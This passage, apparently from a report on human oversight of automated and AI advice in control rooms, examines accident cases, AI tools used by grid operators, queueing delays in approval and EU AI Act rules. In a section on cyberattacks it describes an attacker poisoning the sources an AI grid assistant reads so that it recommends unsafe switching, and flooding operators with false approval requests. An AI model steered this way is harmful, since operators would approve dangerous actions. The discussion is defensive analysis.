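The physics supports part of that reply. ENTSO-E also classes the reactors as static control. They work in large fixed steps, so they could not have smoothly followed the voltage as it rose and fell a few minutes earlier. But after 12:32 the voltage was climbing, and 42 per cent of the reactor capacity was idle. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but they do not establish that the idle reactors alone would have been enough.

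The argument also affects who was responsible, since much of the fault lies with the power stations and the rules they worked under if the missing dynamic control was decisive, and more of it lies with the grid company if the idle reactors were. Bialek gives weight to both. Voltage control was slow because operators switched the reactors by hand and because some transformers that adjust voltage wait before responding, to avoid unnecessary operation. It was also inadequate because conventional power stations delivered less than the rules required and faced no penalty for it.

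Much of the equipment that acted automatically made matters worse. The panel found that some generators had overvoltage protection set below the limits in the rules, so they disconnected too early. Some tripped instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. Each trip protected the plant's own equipment but removed some of the reactive-power absorption that was holding the voltage down on the rest of the grid. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected as the voltage rose, and grid operators could not see or control most of them.

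Automatic load shedding, which responds to low frequency, worked as designed but could not stop a collapse driven by overvoltage. Disconnecting consumers tends to raise voltage further because the lines then carry less power. The panel also simulated a grid with more inertia, which is heavy rotating machinery's tendency to slow changes in frequency, and found that Spain and Portugal would still have lost synchronism.

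An owner who takes the operator out of a fast response therefore also has to check what the automatic equipment will do when every plant reacts at once. The Iberian protection settings had been in place for some time, but no one saw how poorly coordinated they were until the blackout.

Operators had a better chance to intervene before 12:32. Bialek writes that the rise in voltage "was NOT unexpected", and the panel wants operators to see their remaining reserves of reactive power and indicators of a weakened grid in real time. If an AI had warned at 12:22 that the grid had too little reserve left for another rise, operators would have had ten minutes instead of one to connect reactors. It is unknown whether any system could have given that warning with confidence.

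An AI's recommendation to use the damping measures would have been harder for an operator to review. It would have been correct for the oscillation, and it would also have passed a voltage check because the voltage stayed within the permitted range. The operator would have had to ask how much margin was left for the next disturbance to find a reason to object.

Spain has since begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage. ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind in Europe, but Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that an ENTSO-E panel had also blamed overvoltage for a blackout in North Macedonia.

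### North America, August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 reached eight US states and part of Canada. Its final cascade took minutes, but the conditions for it built up over an afternoon in Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the grid.

FirstEnergy's control room relied on software that alerted operators with a message and a sound when something changed on the network. The software stopped shortly after 2 pm. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) traces the failure to an error in a program of some four million lines of code. Over the next two hours, three high-capacity lines short-circuited against trees that the company had not cut back. Just after 4 pm, the Sammis-Star line also disconnected. According to EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*, this closed the main route for power from eastern into northern Ohio and immediately overloaded lines in neighbouring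 areas. The cascade then took about seven minutes.

The operators did not know that the alarm software had failed. A screen without new alarms looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the alarm system has stopped, and they assumed the grid was healthy. This was an error of omission, a kind of error the laboratory experiments hardly tested.

FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, according to the official findings reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. This is a very hard decision for an operator because it is certain to cut off homes and businesses, while the larger loss it is meant to avoid may not happen. If it works, nobody can see the loss it avoided. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarms on their screens, so they had almost no evidence to justify disconnecting customers.

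Any AI that warns operators can fail in the same way. If it loses a data feed or stops calculating, its display may show no warnings. FirstEnergy's operators needed a separate signal showing whether the alarm software was still running. Operators who rely on an AI to spot trouble need one at least as much, because they will probably check less themselves.

### Milford Haven, July 1994

At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, operators had far too many alarms. An electrical storm upset the plant on the morning of 24 July 1994. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The liquid overfilled a drum in the flare system, which carries waste gas away for burning, and a pipe broke. The escaping hydrocarbons exploded about five hours after the upset began.

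HSE's 1997 investigation report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm had taken 10 seconds to read and understand, the two of them sharing the work would have needed about 23 minutes. They could keep up only by acknowledging alarms without reading them. The report concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

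An alarm flood leaves operators less time for review even when the hazard develops slowly. It also makes advice harder to notice and check. An AI recommendation sent to the same alarm list would have been one more message among 275, and to check it, an operator would have had to find a few relevant readings among hundreds.

The alarm flood came at the end, so it does not explain why operators missed the closed valve in the preceding hours. HSE also found that the control-room graphics gave no overview of the process. Comparing flow into the vessel with flow out would have exposed the closed valve, but operators had to piece this together from separate displays while they dealt with the storm's other effects. An AI that grouped alarms by probable cause could have reduced their load. But if it had relied on the false valve position, it would have wrongly concluded that the valve was open, as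 the operators did, only faster.

HSE criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Shutting it down would have worked, and operators could have done so without knowing which valve was wrong. When a plant has a reliable safe state, operators can stop it first and diagnose the fault afterwards. In practice, stopping visibly interrupts production, and operators who believe they are about to solve the problem tend to give themselves a little longer.

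### Marshall, July 2010

The pipeline spill at Marshall, Michigan, is the best documented of the slow accidents, because investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could draw on what the staff said to each other at the time. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) follows the decisions through three shifts in the control room in Edmonton, Canada, where Enbridge ran the line.

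The pipe ruptured at 5:58 pm on 25 July, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Three alarms appeared almost at once. Several more followed within five minutes, including a severe alarm from the leak-detection software, which compares the oil entering a pipeline with the oil leaving it. An analyst responsible for that software attributed the alarm to column separation, a bubble of vapour in a pipe that is not completely full.

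The mistake was plausible because a bubble and a leak look much alike from a control room. In both cases, the pressure is low and operators pump in more oil than arrives at the other end. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* notes that such bubbles, known as column separation, had occurred on this line three times in the previous 12 months. Soon afterwards, the leak alarm cleared because the oil had stopped flowing, as it does after any shutdown, and the operators stopped worrying.

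Operators can tell a bubble from a leak by pumping more oil, because a bubble closes once the pipe is full and a leak does not. But if the pipe has ruptured, the test pumps oil into the countryside. Enbridge's ten-minute rule therefore required operators to shut the line down if pressure had not recovered ten minutes after a start. The company adopted the rule after a 1991 spill in Minnesota. According to an NTSB passage quoted by The Tyee (2012), staff in that spill also suspected a bubble (column separation) and pumped oil into a ruptured line for more than an hour.

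The night shift started the line at 4:04 am. Nobody had told the operator about the previous evening's alarms, and Enbridge did not require a written handover. Leak alarms returned within eight minutes, and the analyst on duty again diagnosed column separation. By 4:24 the ten minutes had passed and there was still almost no pressure beyond Marshall, but a shift lead and the analyst told the operator to continue. A colleague then produced a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the pipe, and another shift lead estimated that about 20 minutes would be enough.

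The operator stopped the pumps at about 5:03, after telling the terminal operator that either the line had drained or it was leaking. Oil had been entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, and the terminal at the far end had received 71,062 gallons since the start.

At 6:35 the shift lead telephoned a supervisor, who saw two possibilities, a leak or column separation. The analyst called the alarm false, saying the software was unreliable when column separation was present. This reasoning was circular because it assumed column separation, the diagnosis in doubt. The analyst did have one sound reason to distrust the software, which was that nobody had adjusted it for an out-of-service pumping station. The supervisor advised trying again.

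A second start at 7:20 ended in the same way after about half an hour. The operator told the terminal that "something about this feels wrong" and went off shift. An operator on the next shift found the previous evening's sharp pressure drop in the records and raised it immediately. At 10:16 a shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. The manager didn't think it was necessary, since nobody had called about a smell, and he was willing to let them start the line a third time.

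Residents had been reporting a smell to the county's emergency number since 9:25 the evening before, but neither they nor the dispatchers had contacted Enbridge. A gas company worker called the control room at 11:17 am, more than 17 hours after the rupture. The staff began closing the valves a minute later.

The two restarts supplied 81 per cent of the 843,444 gallons spilled. If operators had stopped the first restart after ten minutes and not tried again, they would have added roughly 75,000 gallons to the spill instead of about 683,000, assuming a constant rate. That would have cut the total spill by about 70 per cent.

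The ten-minute rule was in effect a timeout default that required staff to stop if they could not explain the readings in time. The rule existed because of an earlier accident of the same kind, and it failed because the people under pressure could extend the time limit. An AI system with a timeout default could fail in the same way if the operator, or a supervisor on the telephone, can add another 20 minutes whenever an answer seems close.

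### Right software and wrong advice

The leak-detection software at Marshall was conventional, but the way staff treated it is closely relevant to how operators might treat an AI. Its alarms were repeatedly correct, and staff overruled them. This is the opposite of automation bias, and false alarms probably explain much of it. Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety specialist, told Inside Climate News that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. Kerstholt's students started their diagnosis later when false alarms were frequent, and Enbridge's staff went further and explained the alarms away.

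The staff also relied too much on advice from human analysts. The analysts on both shifts were the software specialists, and each gave a confident diagnosis that others accepted despite their doubts. An AI that explains readings to operators would take over much of the analyst's role. If it had attributed each alarm to column separation and given a plausible reason, the operators at Marshall would have had even less cause to press their doubts.

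Operators, shift leads, analysts, a supervisor and a regional manager reviewed the decision. The operator on duty when the pipe ruptured had 29 years of experience. Nearly all of the reviewers relied on the same pressure readings and the same explanation for them, so each additional reviewer added little. Independent evidence was available in Michigan, where someone on the ground could have seen or smelled the oil.

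### The cases side by side

The times in this table start and end at different events, because the accidents do not offer a common starting point.

| Accident | Available time | Information shown | Action that would have worked | Why operators did not take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 57 seconds from the start of the final voltage rise to the first major trip | Voltage below 420 kilovolts when the rise began | More reactive-power absorption, ready before the rise | They could not switch reactors by hand quickly enough |
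| North America, 2003 | Nearly 2 hours from the alarm software's failure to the loss of the Sammis-Star line | No new alarms | Disconnecting part of the Cleveland area | They did not know that the software had failed or how weak the grid was |
| Milford Haven, 1994 | About 5 hours from the upset to the explosion | A closed valve shown as open, then 275 alarms in 11 minutes | Shutting down the unit | They were trying to keep it running and had no overview of the process |
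| Marshall, 2010 | About 10 hours from the first alarms to the first restart | Low pressure and correct leak alarms | Keeping the line shut and sending someone to look | They took the signs of a leak for column separation |

In Spain, operators did not have enough time to respond. In the other three cases, operators misunderstood what was happening in the process, and more time would not have helped unless someone had looked for new information. A time-reliability curve does not capture this problem. The staff at Marshall, for example, responded promptly but with the wrong diagnosis.

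None of the four accidents is a good test of the middle of the range. The ten-minute emergency that ended in an explosion at T2 Laboratories comes closer, but it too is a single case and cannot show how other crews would have done.

### Hindsight

Because investigators know the outcome, they can pick out the readings that pointed to the disaster, but the operators saw those readings among many irrelevant ones. The actions in the table's fourth column also look obvious because we know the outcome.

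Simple arithmetic helps separate fair criticism from hindsight at Marshall. Kuprewicz's figure, taken literally, means that one leak alarm in 100 is real. This example also assumes that a rupture never lets the pressure recover, and that a genuine bubble fails to close within the estimated time in one case in 20, a figure invented for illustration. On these assumptions, the probability of a rupture was 1 per cent on the first evening, so column separation was a sensible guess. The probability rose to about 17 per cent after the first failed restart and, if the two failures counted as independent evidence, to about 80 per cent after the second.

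On these numbers, the evening shift made an understandable mistake, but the second restart had a one-in-six chance of pumping oil out of a broken pipe. The regional manager then approved a third start when a rupture was the most likely explanation. Other assumptions would give different figures, but the diagnosis still stayed the same while the evidence changed during the night. The operators' recorded doubts support the same conclusion, and hindsight cannot have influenced them because the operators voiced them before anyone knew about the rupture.

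The National Energy Board, Canada's pipeline regulator at the time, concluded that Enbridge had repeatedly misinterpreted the alarms and failed to follow approved procedures. That description is fair, but it does not explain why experienced people believed the wrong diagnosis all night.

Official reports on the 2003 blackout also focus on people. NERC set voluntary reliability rules for the North American grid. Its report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and looks for the causes in what individuals and organisations decided or failed to do. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) said that the blackout could have been prevented, and its first recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties.

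This emphasis is persuasive for tree-cutting, which FirstEnergy had months to do. It is less fair to the operators on shift that afternoon, who could hardly respond to a failure that their screens did not show. Investigators of an accident involving an AI adviser would face the same choice. They could accurately record that the operator approved a bad recommendation, or they could ask whether anyone in the operator's position could have recognised it as bad in the time available.

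The evidence about the Iberian blackout also has gaps. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel had significant difficulty obtaining good data from several Spanish distribution and generating companies, and that some data was still missing when it wrote its first report. The panel could not explain why some of the small generators dropped out in the final minute. The panel included an expert from Red Eléctrica, although experts from two unaffected grid companies led the work and regulators took part. It did not try to assign liability, which may have made it easier for the companies to agree on the technical account but leaves open who should have acted.

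### The upsets that nobody investigates

If operators corrected 99 of every 100 upsets, investigators would study the one that operators failed to correct. Operators failed in all four investigated accidents, so these cases can be used to identify how operators fail, but not to estimate how often.

Operators' successes are rarely recorded, but some from the morning of 28 April were. Operators damped two oscillations, and the reactors they connected helped to keep the voltage stable until 12:32. According to the part of the report reprinted by gruizlegal, none of the oscillations met any criterion of Europe's incident scale. European rules require an expert panel only for incidents in the upper grades of that scale, so no such panel would have examined the operators' work if something else had not gone wrong ten minutes later and brought down the grid.

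The three earlier column separations at Enbridge are similar. Staff presumably diagnosed them correctly and restarted the line, and the events became public because the fourth diagnosis was wrong. Measuring how well operators distinguish leaks from column separations would require data on every time they had to decide, including the times that ended well.

Such data would be even more useful for AI advice. An owner could record every recommendation, how long the operator spent reviewing it, what the operator did and what happened to the process. Without such records, the first detailed account of a review may well come from an accident in which the review failed. ENTSO-E's panel similarly suggests a routine check of conventional equipment after every unexpected generator trip, so that grid companies find faulty settings before a major accident.

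## AI systems now in use and how operators supervise them

Grid operators have few AI recommendations to review so far, because most of the AI that grid organisations describe as in use produces forecasts or summaries. ERCOT's 2025 white paper describes real-time recommendations as a potential use. The two tools ERCOT had in service were for forecasting, one for the energy stored in the grid's batteries and one for the demand of large consumers that can vary their use. They forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps.

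Nobody has to approve a forecast, because it changes nothing on the grid by itself. A wrong forecast can still lead operators to count on batteries that will be empty by the evening, but a two-hour horizon gives them some time to notice stored energy diverging from the prediction. ERCOT averages the results of seven models and adds another for some extreme weather. The average alone does not show how far the models disagree, and strong disagreement would be a sign that operators should not rely on the forecast.

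ERCOT also thinks large language models could suggest actions in an emergency, including when to disconnect consumers. Operators would then receive AI advice when they have the least time to check it. ERCOT says AI adoption has been slow, partly because people find it hard to see how the models reach their results.

Other grid organisations were at a similar stage. ISON's *AI in power systems* (2024), a brief by organisations that run power systems, mentions tools for building chatbots that answer staff questions about company policies and desk procedures. Research was still under way to define what automated decision support should do. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also draws its lessons from experiments, at a large American grid organisation.

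*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory study (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), reports that the California grid organisation CAISO is testing an assistant called Genie. Companies send CAISO reports of equipment they are taking out of service, many in free text, and operators review them manually, often under time pressure, to work out the effect on the grid. Genie extracts the relevant details, compares them with grid and weather data, and summarises the results in plain language. It mainly supports outage scheduling, so an operator who doubts a summary has time to check the original report. The more likely danger is that a summary omits an important outage, because the operator would then have no reason to look for it.

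### An assistant for alarm floods

The National Laboratory of the Rockies, in the United States, is developing tools for more urgent work. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, by Kroposki, describes eGridGPT, which combines a language model with a simulation of the grid, and SEA-IT, an alarm tool built on it. One intended use is handling a flood of 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. In an example, SEA-IT identifies from the alarms that measurements from several substations have stopped, lines are overloading and the frequency is falling. It proposes a remedy for each problem, and the operator answers yes or no.

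Grouping alarms by cause would have helped the operators at Milford Haven. But the stakes of the three questions in the example differ greatly. One is whether to rerun a power-flow calculation, which is harmless if unnecessary. Another is whether to change the output of power stations while the frequency is falling. An operator who has just approved the calculation could easily approve the change in output just as quickly, although only the second decision needs a careful check. And because measurements are missing from several substations, the simulation that would normally support this check may be out of date.

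According to *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), the tool runs on the laboratory's own computers instead of a cloud service, with funding from the US Department of Energy. Choi lists several obstacles to adoption, including confidentiality agreements that keep grid data out of training and extreme events that the AI has never encountered. Neither Kroposki nor Choi names a grid company that uses the tool in a live control room or says how long operators need to answer the tool's questions.

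GridOptions, the only recommendation tool known to be in a transmission company's control room, works a day ahead. The grid assistant that produced its ranked list in three seconds was tested in a simulation study.

### Systems that act without asking

Some AI systems already act without a person approving each action. Stewart and colleagues describe one at the power company Entergy Louisiana that uses smart meter data to reroute power and isolate faults automatically. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 minutes without power, about 90 minutes per outage. Stewart and colleagues got these figures second-hand, and outages that did not happen are hard to count. The system also predicts which transformers are close to failure so that crews can replace them. People have days or weeks to decide on a replacement but no time to review automatic rerouting, and the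 reported total does not separate the outages prevented by each. The figures also do not include how often the system switched power incorrectly.

Californian power companies use sensors and AI to look for fire risk near their lines, and a warning about a line can trigger a power cut on that line. In the earlier calculation, Lw is the loss from an unnecessary power cut and Ln is the loss from a wildfire. Because Ln is far larger, waiting for approval is hard to justify when a line is sparking in dry grass. But an unnecessary cut still does harm, particularly to people who depend on medical equipment at home.

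In the chemical industry, the best-known case is a distillation column in Japan. Yokogawa, which makes control systems, announced in 2022 that an AI using reinforcement learning had controlled the column for 35 days, setting valves that staff had previously adjusted by hand because conventional controllers could not manage them. ENEOS Materials, the plant's current owner, adopted the system permanently in 2023 after about a year of operation. The AI controlled only one column, which considerably limited the harm it could do, although the companies described it as controlling a chemical plant. The claims that it kept the product within specification and saved energy come from the companies themselves.

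In 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind gave operators at Google's data centres recommendations for running the cooling equipment. Operators said that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, so in 2018 DeepMind announced a version that acts without their approval. Every five minutes it chooses settings that should save energy and discards any it rates as low-confidence. The local control system then checks the rest against limits that the operators have set. Operators can switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time. DeepMind reported energy savings of around 30 per cent, which is again a company's own figure.

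| System | Stage | What the AI produces | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's forecasting tools | In use | Forecasts from two hours to a week ahead | Nobody; operators decide how to use them |
| GridOptions | In use | Options for relieving congestion a day ahead | Operators |
| Genie at CAISO | Pilot | Summaries of outage reports | Operators decide about the outages |
| SEA-IT | Research tool | Diagnoses and recommendations during alarm floods | Operators, with a yes or a no |
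| Entergy Louisiana | In use | Rerouting, and warnings about transformers | Apparently nobody, for the rerouting |
| ENEOS Materials | In use since 2023 | Valve settings on one distillation column | Nobody each time |
| Google's data centres | Announced in 2018 | Cooling settings every five minutes | Nobody each time; operators can switch it off |

The systems that act alone do so within narrow limits. Stewart and colleagues place autonomous control of grid protection in the highest of their four classes of consequence because it could, for example, split the grid unnecessarily in response to false frequency readings. They rate the consequences of not using it as only moderate. Both ratings are judgments, but together they are a reason not to rush its adoption. Stewart and colleagues, like Marot and colleagues, also warn that operators may lose skills as AI takes over. CIGRE, an international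 association of power engineers, warns that with less oversight of the AI, people may also understand its effects less.

Stewart and colleagues want people to approve actions with serious consequences, such as opening a breaker on a transmission line. They also foresee AI in field equipment isolating faults in less than a second. These positions conflict when a fault requires a transmission breaker to open at once, because the action has serious consequences but leaves no time for approval. The owner therefore needs to consider both how much harm an action could do and how much time is available when deciding who should control it.

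### When requests queue up

Google's cooling system makes 12 decisions an hour at each data centre. If an operator took two minutes to review each decision, reviewing them would take 24 minutes of every hour for one data centre. Three data centres would produce 36 decisions an hour, but the operator could review only 30, so the backlog would keep growing.

Delays become serious well before that point. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random at an average rate λ (lambda), and one operator clears them at an average rate μ (mu), taking them in order of arrival. If λ is less than μ, the average time from a request's arrival to the operator's decision is:

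mean delay = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

The share of requests that take longer than a time t is:

P(delay > t) = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

The delay includes the review itself. With two-minute reviews, μ is 30 an hour, and the results are:

| Requests an hour | Share of the operator's time spent reviewing | Mean delay | Share taking more than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 2.5 minutes | 2% |
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 8% |
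| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 37% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 61% |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 85% |

An operator who receives 27 requests an hour has time to review them all, with six minutes to spare. Yet most requests take more than ten minutes, because requests that arrive close together form a queue and the operator has little spare time to catch up. Going from 15 requests an hour to 27 nearly doubles the work but makes the delay five times as long.

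The model assumes that review times vary widely around their average. If every review took exactly two minutes, the mean delay at 27 requests an hour would be 11 minutes instead of 20, still too long for the tank in the earlier example. Longer reviews increase the delay more. If a proper check averages six minutes, the operator can clear ten an hour, and just five requests an hour produce a mean delay of 12 minutes.

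### Why real upsets are worse

The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently, and in an upset they don't. A storm that brings down several power lines gives an AI many problems to report at once. If 30 requests arrive together and each takes two minutes, the operator answers the last one after an hour. If every request needs an answer within ten minutes, 25 are late.

One such burst every two hours averages 15 requests an hour. The table gives a late share of 8 per cent at that rate, but the share is 83 per cent when the requests arrive in bursts, even though the operator, the reviews and the daily workload are the same. An owner who plans staffing from the daily average could therefore wrongly conclude that one operator has plenty of time.

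A second operator almost completely solves the problem of steady traffic. When two people share a queue of 27 requests an hour, the mean delay is about two and a half minutes. The second operator helps much less with a burst of 30 requests, because two people would answer only ten of them within ten minutes. Answering all 30 in that time would take six operators, most of whom would have nothing to review on an ordinary day.

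An easier remedy is for the operator to check less carefully. At 27 requests an hour, cutting the average review from two minutes to one reduces the mean delay from 20 minutes to less than two. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, because people speed up when they can see a queue. The records would then show prompt answers even though the checks had become worthless.

Sorting requests by deadline helps somewhat, because an operator who takes them in order of arrival will spend time on some that have already expired. Grouping alarms helps more. At two minutes each, reviewing 1,000 alarms an hour individually would take at least 34 people. If SEA-IT reduced them to 20 recommendations spread evenly enough over the hour, one operator could review them with a mean delay of six minutes. But each recommendation would rest on about 50 alarms, and a wrong grouping would be much harder to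 spot than a wrong alarm.

### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested this kind of arrangement on city streets. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

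According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and normally cross without help. Occasionally a car sends a request for a person to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but these requests rose sharply and created a backlog. Some answers came late, and Waymo accepts that this contributed to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

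A person was therefore involved only when a car requested confirmation. This is a sensible way to save human attention on an ordinary day, because most decisions never reach the queue. It fails when one event causes many cars to send requests at once. Waymo says the confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages. It had introduced them early in its deployment as a precaution. By December the fleet had grown, so more cars could send requests at the same time, and Waymo still had to adapt the checks to the larger number.

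A car does not proceed while it waits for an answer, which is usually close to a safe state for a single car. Dozens of stationary cars at junctions can block other traffic, including fire engines, so this default becomes more dangerous as more requests time out. The earlier calculation assumed a fixed loss from inaction for each request, but in San Francisco that loss seems to have risen with the length of the queue.

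Waymo eventually stopped the service in the area by directing the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in groups. This fleet-wide decision removed the need to answer cars one by one. A control room could use a similar measure when requests exceed what its operators can review, provided the process has a state in which it can wait.

The press confirms part of this account. Bloomberg's first report independently describes the stationary cars. For the backlog of requests, however, Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) and Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) repeat Waymo's statement. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis to prevent future power outage chaos* (2025) reports that the remote assistance system failed to work as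 expected because so many vehicles were shutting down, which broadly agrees with Waymo's version but adds no measurements. The evidence that requests piled up is good, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing fault, but the size of the backlog is unknown.

Waymo has not said how many requests the cars made, how many people were answering or how long the cars waited, so nobody outside the company can apply the queue formula. At an invented rate of one request per 20 crossings, the day's crossings would have produced 350 requests. At 30 seconds each, those requests would take nearly three hours of work, which a few people could do over a day but not in the first quarter of an hour.

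Waymo's remedy is to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they request confirmation less often and cross "more decisively". This lowers λ in the formula and works even when requests come in bursts. It also removes human review from decisions that Waymo previously thought worth confirming. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often staff corrected the cars, a figure Waymo does not give. If staff confirmed nearly every choice, the checks mostly added delay, but if they often disagreed, the new software has to make up for the loss of their judgment.

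According to Insurance Journal, Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should respond to such a failure by demanding proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be harder to handle than a power cut because it could damage roads and telephone networks as well as traffic lights, so more cars would need help when fewer had a working connection to request it.

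### Attacks at machine speed

Unlike the hazards discussed so far, a cyberattack comes at a time someone has chosen. In *SoK*, a survey from the Australian research agency CSIRO, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) argue that the security of critical infrastructure has long been based on the assumption that decisions are made at a human pace. Attackers with the latest AI, they write, can find targets, adapt their methods and coordinate the stages of an attack faster, leaving defenders less time to respond. They also expect the AI that infrastructure owners install to make some decisions too quickly for people to intervene.

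These claims are arguments from the literature. Thapa and colleagues collected publications and sorted their contents by fifty questions, a qualitative method that can show which dangers researchers write about. They did not measure how quickly attacks develop or operators respond, so the survey provides no hazard onset speed for the equation in the second section. They propose that owners judge their systems partly by the time from detecting an attack to containing it. An owner could measure this time in an exercise and compare it with the time operators need to approve the containment.

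"Machine speed" also describes only part of an attack on a physical process. Software can change a setting or lock operators out of a screen in well under a second, but the tank in the earlier example would still take 20 minutes to overflow because the attacker cannot make the pump exceed its capacity. The attacker can, however, falsify the level reading so that no alarm sounds and that time passes before anyone notices. In the Milford Haven accident, a valve that wrongly appeared open misled operators for hours. In a power grid, the physical process is fast as well, and an attacker who disconnected enough generation could start a cascade too fast for any operator to review.

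The survey's main example, which does not depend on speed, is a hypothetical grid company that uses an AI assistant to look up manuals, incident records and notes on the network. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The operator, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts it because it seems to follow the procedure. Checking the recommendation against the manual would not help if the attacker had altered the manual. To catch the error, the operator would need an independent source and a reason to look for one.

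Attackers can also exploit queues of approval requests. Someone who can feed false readings to an AI can make it produce requests, and 30 harmless ones at two minutes each would occupy an operator for an hour. The operator would review a dangerous recommendation among them hurriedly or not at all. Removing the approval requirement would prevent this delay, but false readings could then cause actions directly, which is the danger Stewart and colleagues see in autonomous grid protection.

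Defenders can use AI too. Stewart and colleagues cite systems that reportedly detect attacks on the automatic control of power stations in nearly real time and explain them in ordinary language. A clear explanation could shorten the operator's review, but a system could explain a wrong diagnosis just as clearly. The reports concern detection, so they do not show that operators contained an attack any sooner.

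### Overrides and review times

No owner or developer of the systems described here has published how often operators overrule the AI in service or how long they take to decide. ERCOT describes its forecasts but not what operators do with them. Entergy Louisiana reports the number of outages avoided, and Waymo reports the number of junctions crossed. This information shows how useful the AI is, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether anyone is catching the AI's mistakes.

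The omission of review time starts with the advice owners receive on assessing AI. Stewart and colleagues propose three measures: how much of the time the system is available, how accurate it is and how long it takes. They measure the last from the collection of data to the delivery of a usable output. Operators review the output after that, so a company could follow the advice without recording how long the review takes.

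Even if companies published override rates, these alone would show little about how well operators catch the AI's errors. The operator in the earlier example caught 60 per cent of the AI's errors and wrongly rejected 1 per cent of its correct advice. If the AI were wrong in 5 per cent of cases, this operator would overrule about 4 recommendations in 100. An operator who rejected 4 in 100 at random would have the same override rate but catch hardly any errors. To distinguish the two, the owner has to find out afterwards which recommendations were wrong, including those the operator approved. This is difficult for rejected recommendations because nobody carried them out.

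Review times averaged over a year would mostly reflect quiet days, which the queue calculation shows are a poor guide to delays during a burst. The useful figures are the longest delays, the number of requests waiting at the time, and whether operators caught fewer errors as the queue grew. Owners could collect the first two automatically from existing logs. To measure the third, they would have to insert known errors, which is safe in a simulator or in a system that only displays its advice, but hardly safe in a live plant.

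Companies have some reasons not to publish records of missed errors. Records of grid operation are sensitive, as the confidentiality agreements on Choi's list suggest, and publishing missed errors would expose companies to lawsuits. Many of the tools are also too new to have produced many errors. But the owners of systems that have run for years could publish totals without revealing sensitive details about the plant. Until some of them do, there will be no control-room data to test the assumption that operators catch 60 per cent of errors.

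## What laws and official guidance ask of the operator

Lawmakers have begun to require human oversight of AI without control-room data on how well that oversight works. Their rules mostly apply to companies and public agencies, which must train and equip operators and allow them to intervene.

### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), bans some uses of AI and places its heaviest remaining duties on systems it classes as high-risk. AI for infrastructure is high-risk if its developer intends it as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That list does not include chemical plants, but AI built into regulated products can also be high-risk under a separate provision.

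In July 2026 the EU narrowed the meaning of "safety component" through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. According to its explanatory introduction, a system has a safety function if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or automation do not qualify.

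This gives developers a good deal of influence over their own classification. A developer could describe a grid assistant that recommends switching actions as a way to use power lines efficiently or to prevent blackouts. The first description might keep it out of the high-risk class, although an operator who approves a bad recommendation would face the same overloaded line under either description. The word "solely" limits this influence, since any additional safety purpose should return the system to the high-risk class.

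### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article also lists five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability that Article 14 requires | What it takes during an upset |
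|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Operators can learn the limits beforehand. Noticing an anomaly takes live time, at least 114 seconds in the small air separation experiment |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Almost no time, but awareness alone probably does little |
| Interpret the output correctly | A large part of the review time, which had an assumed median of 6 minutes in the tank example |
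| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | Seconds to reject a recommendation, but longer to find a better action. Operators can reverse many switching actions but cannot recover oil pumped through a broken pipe with a click |
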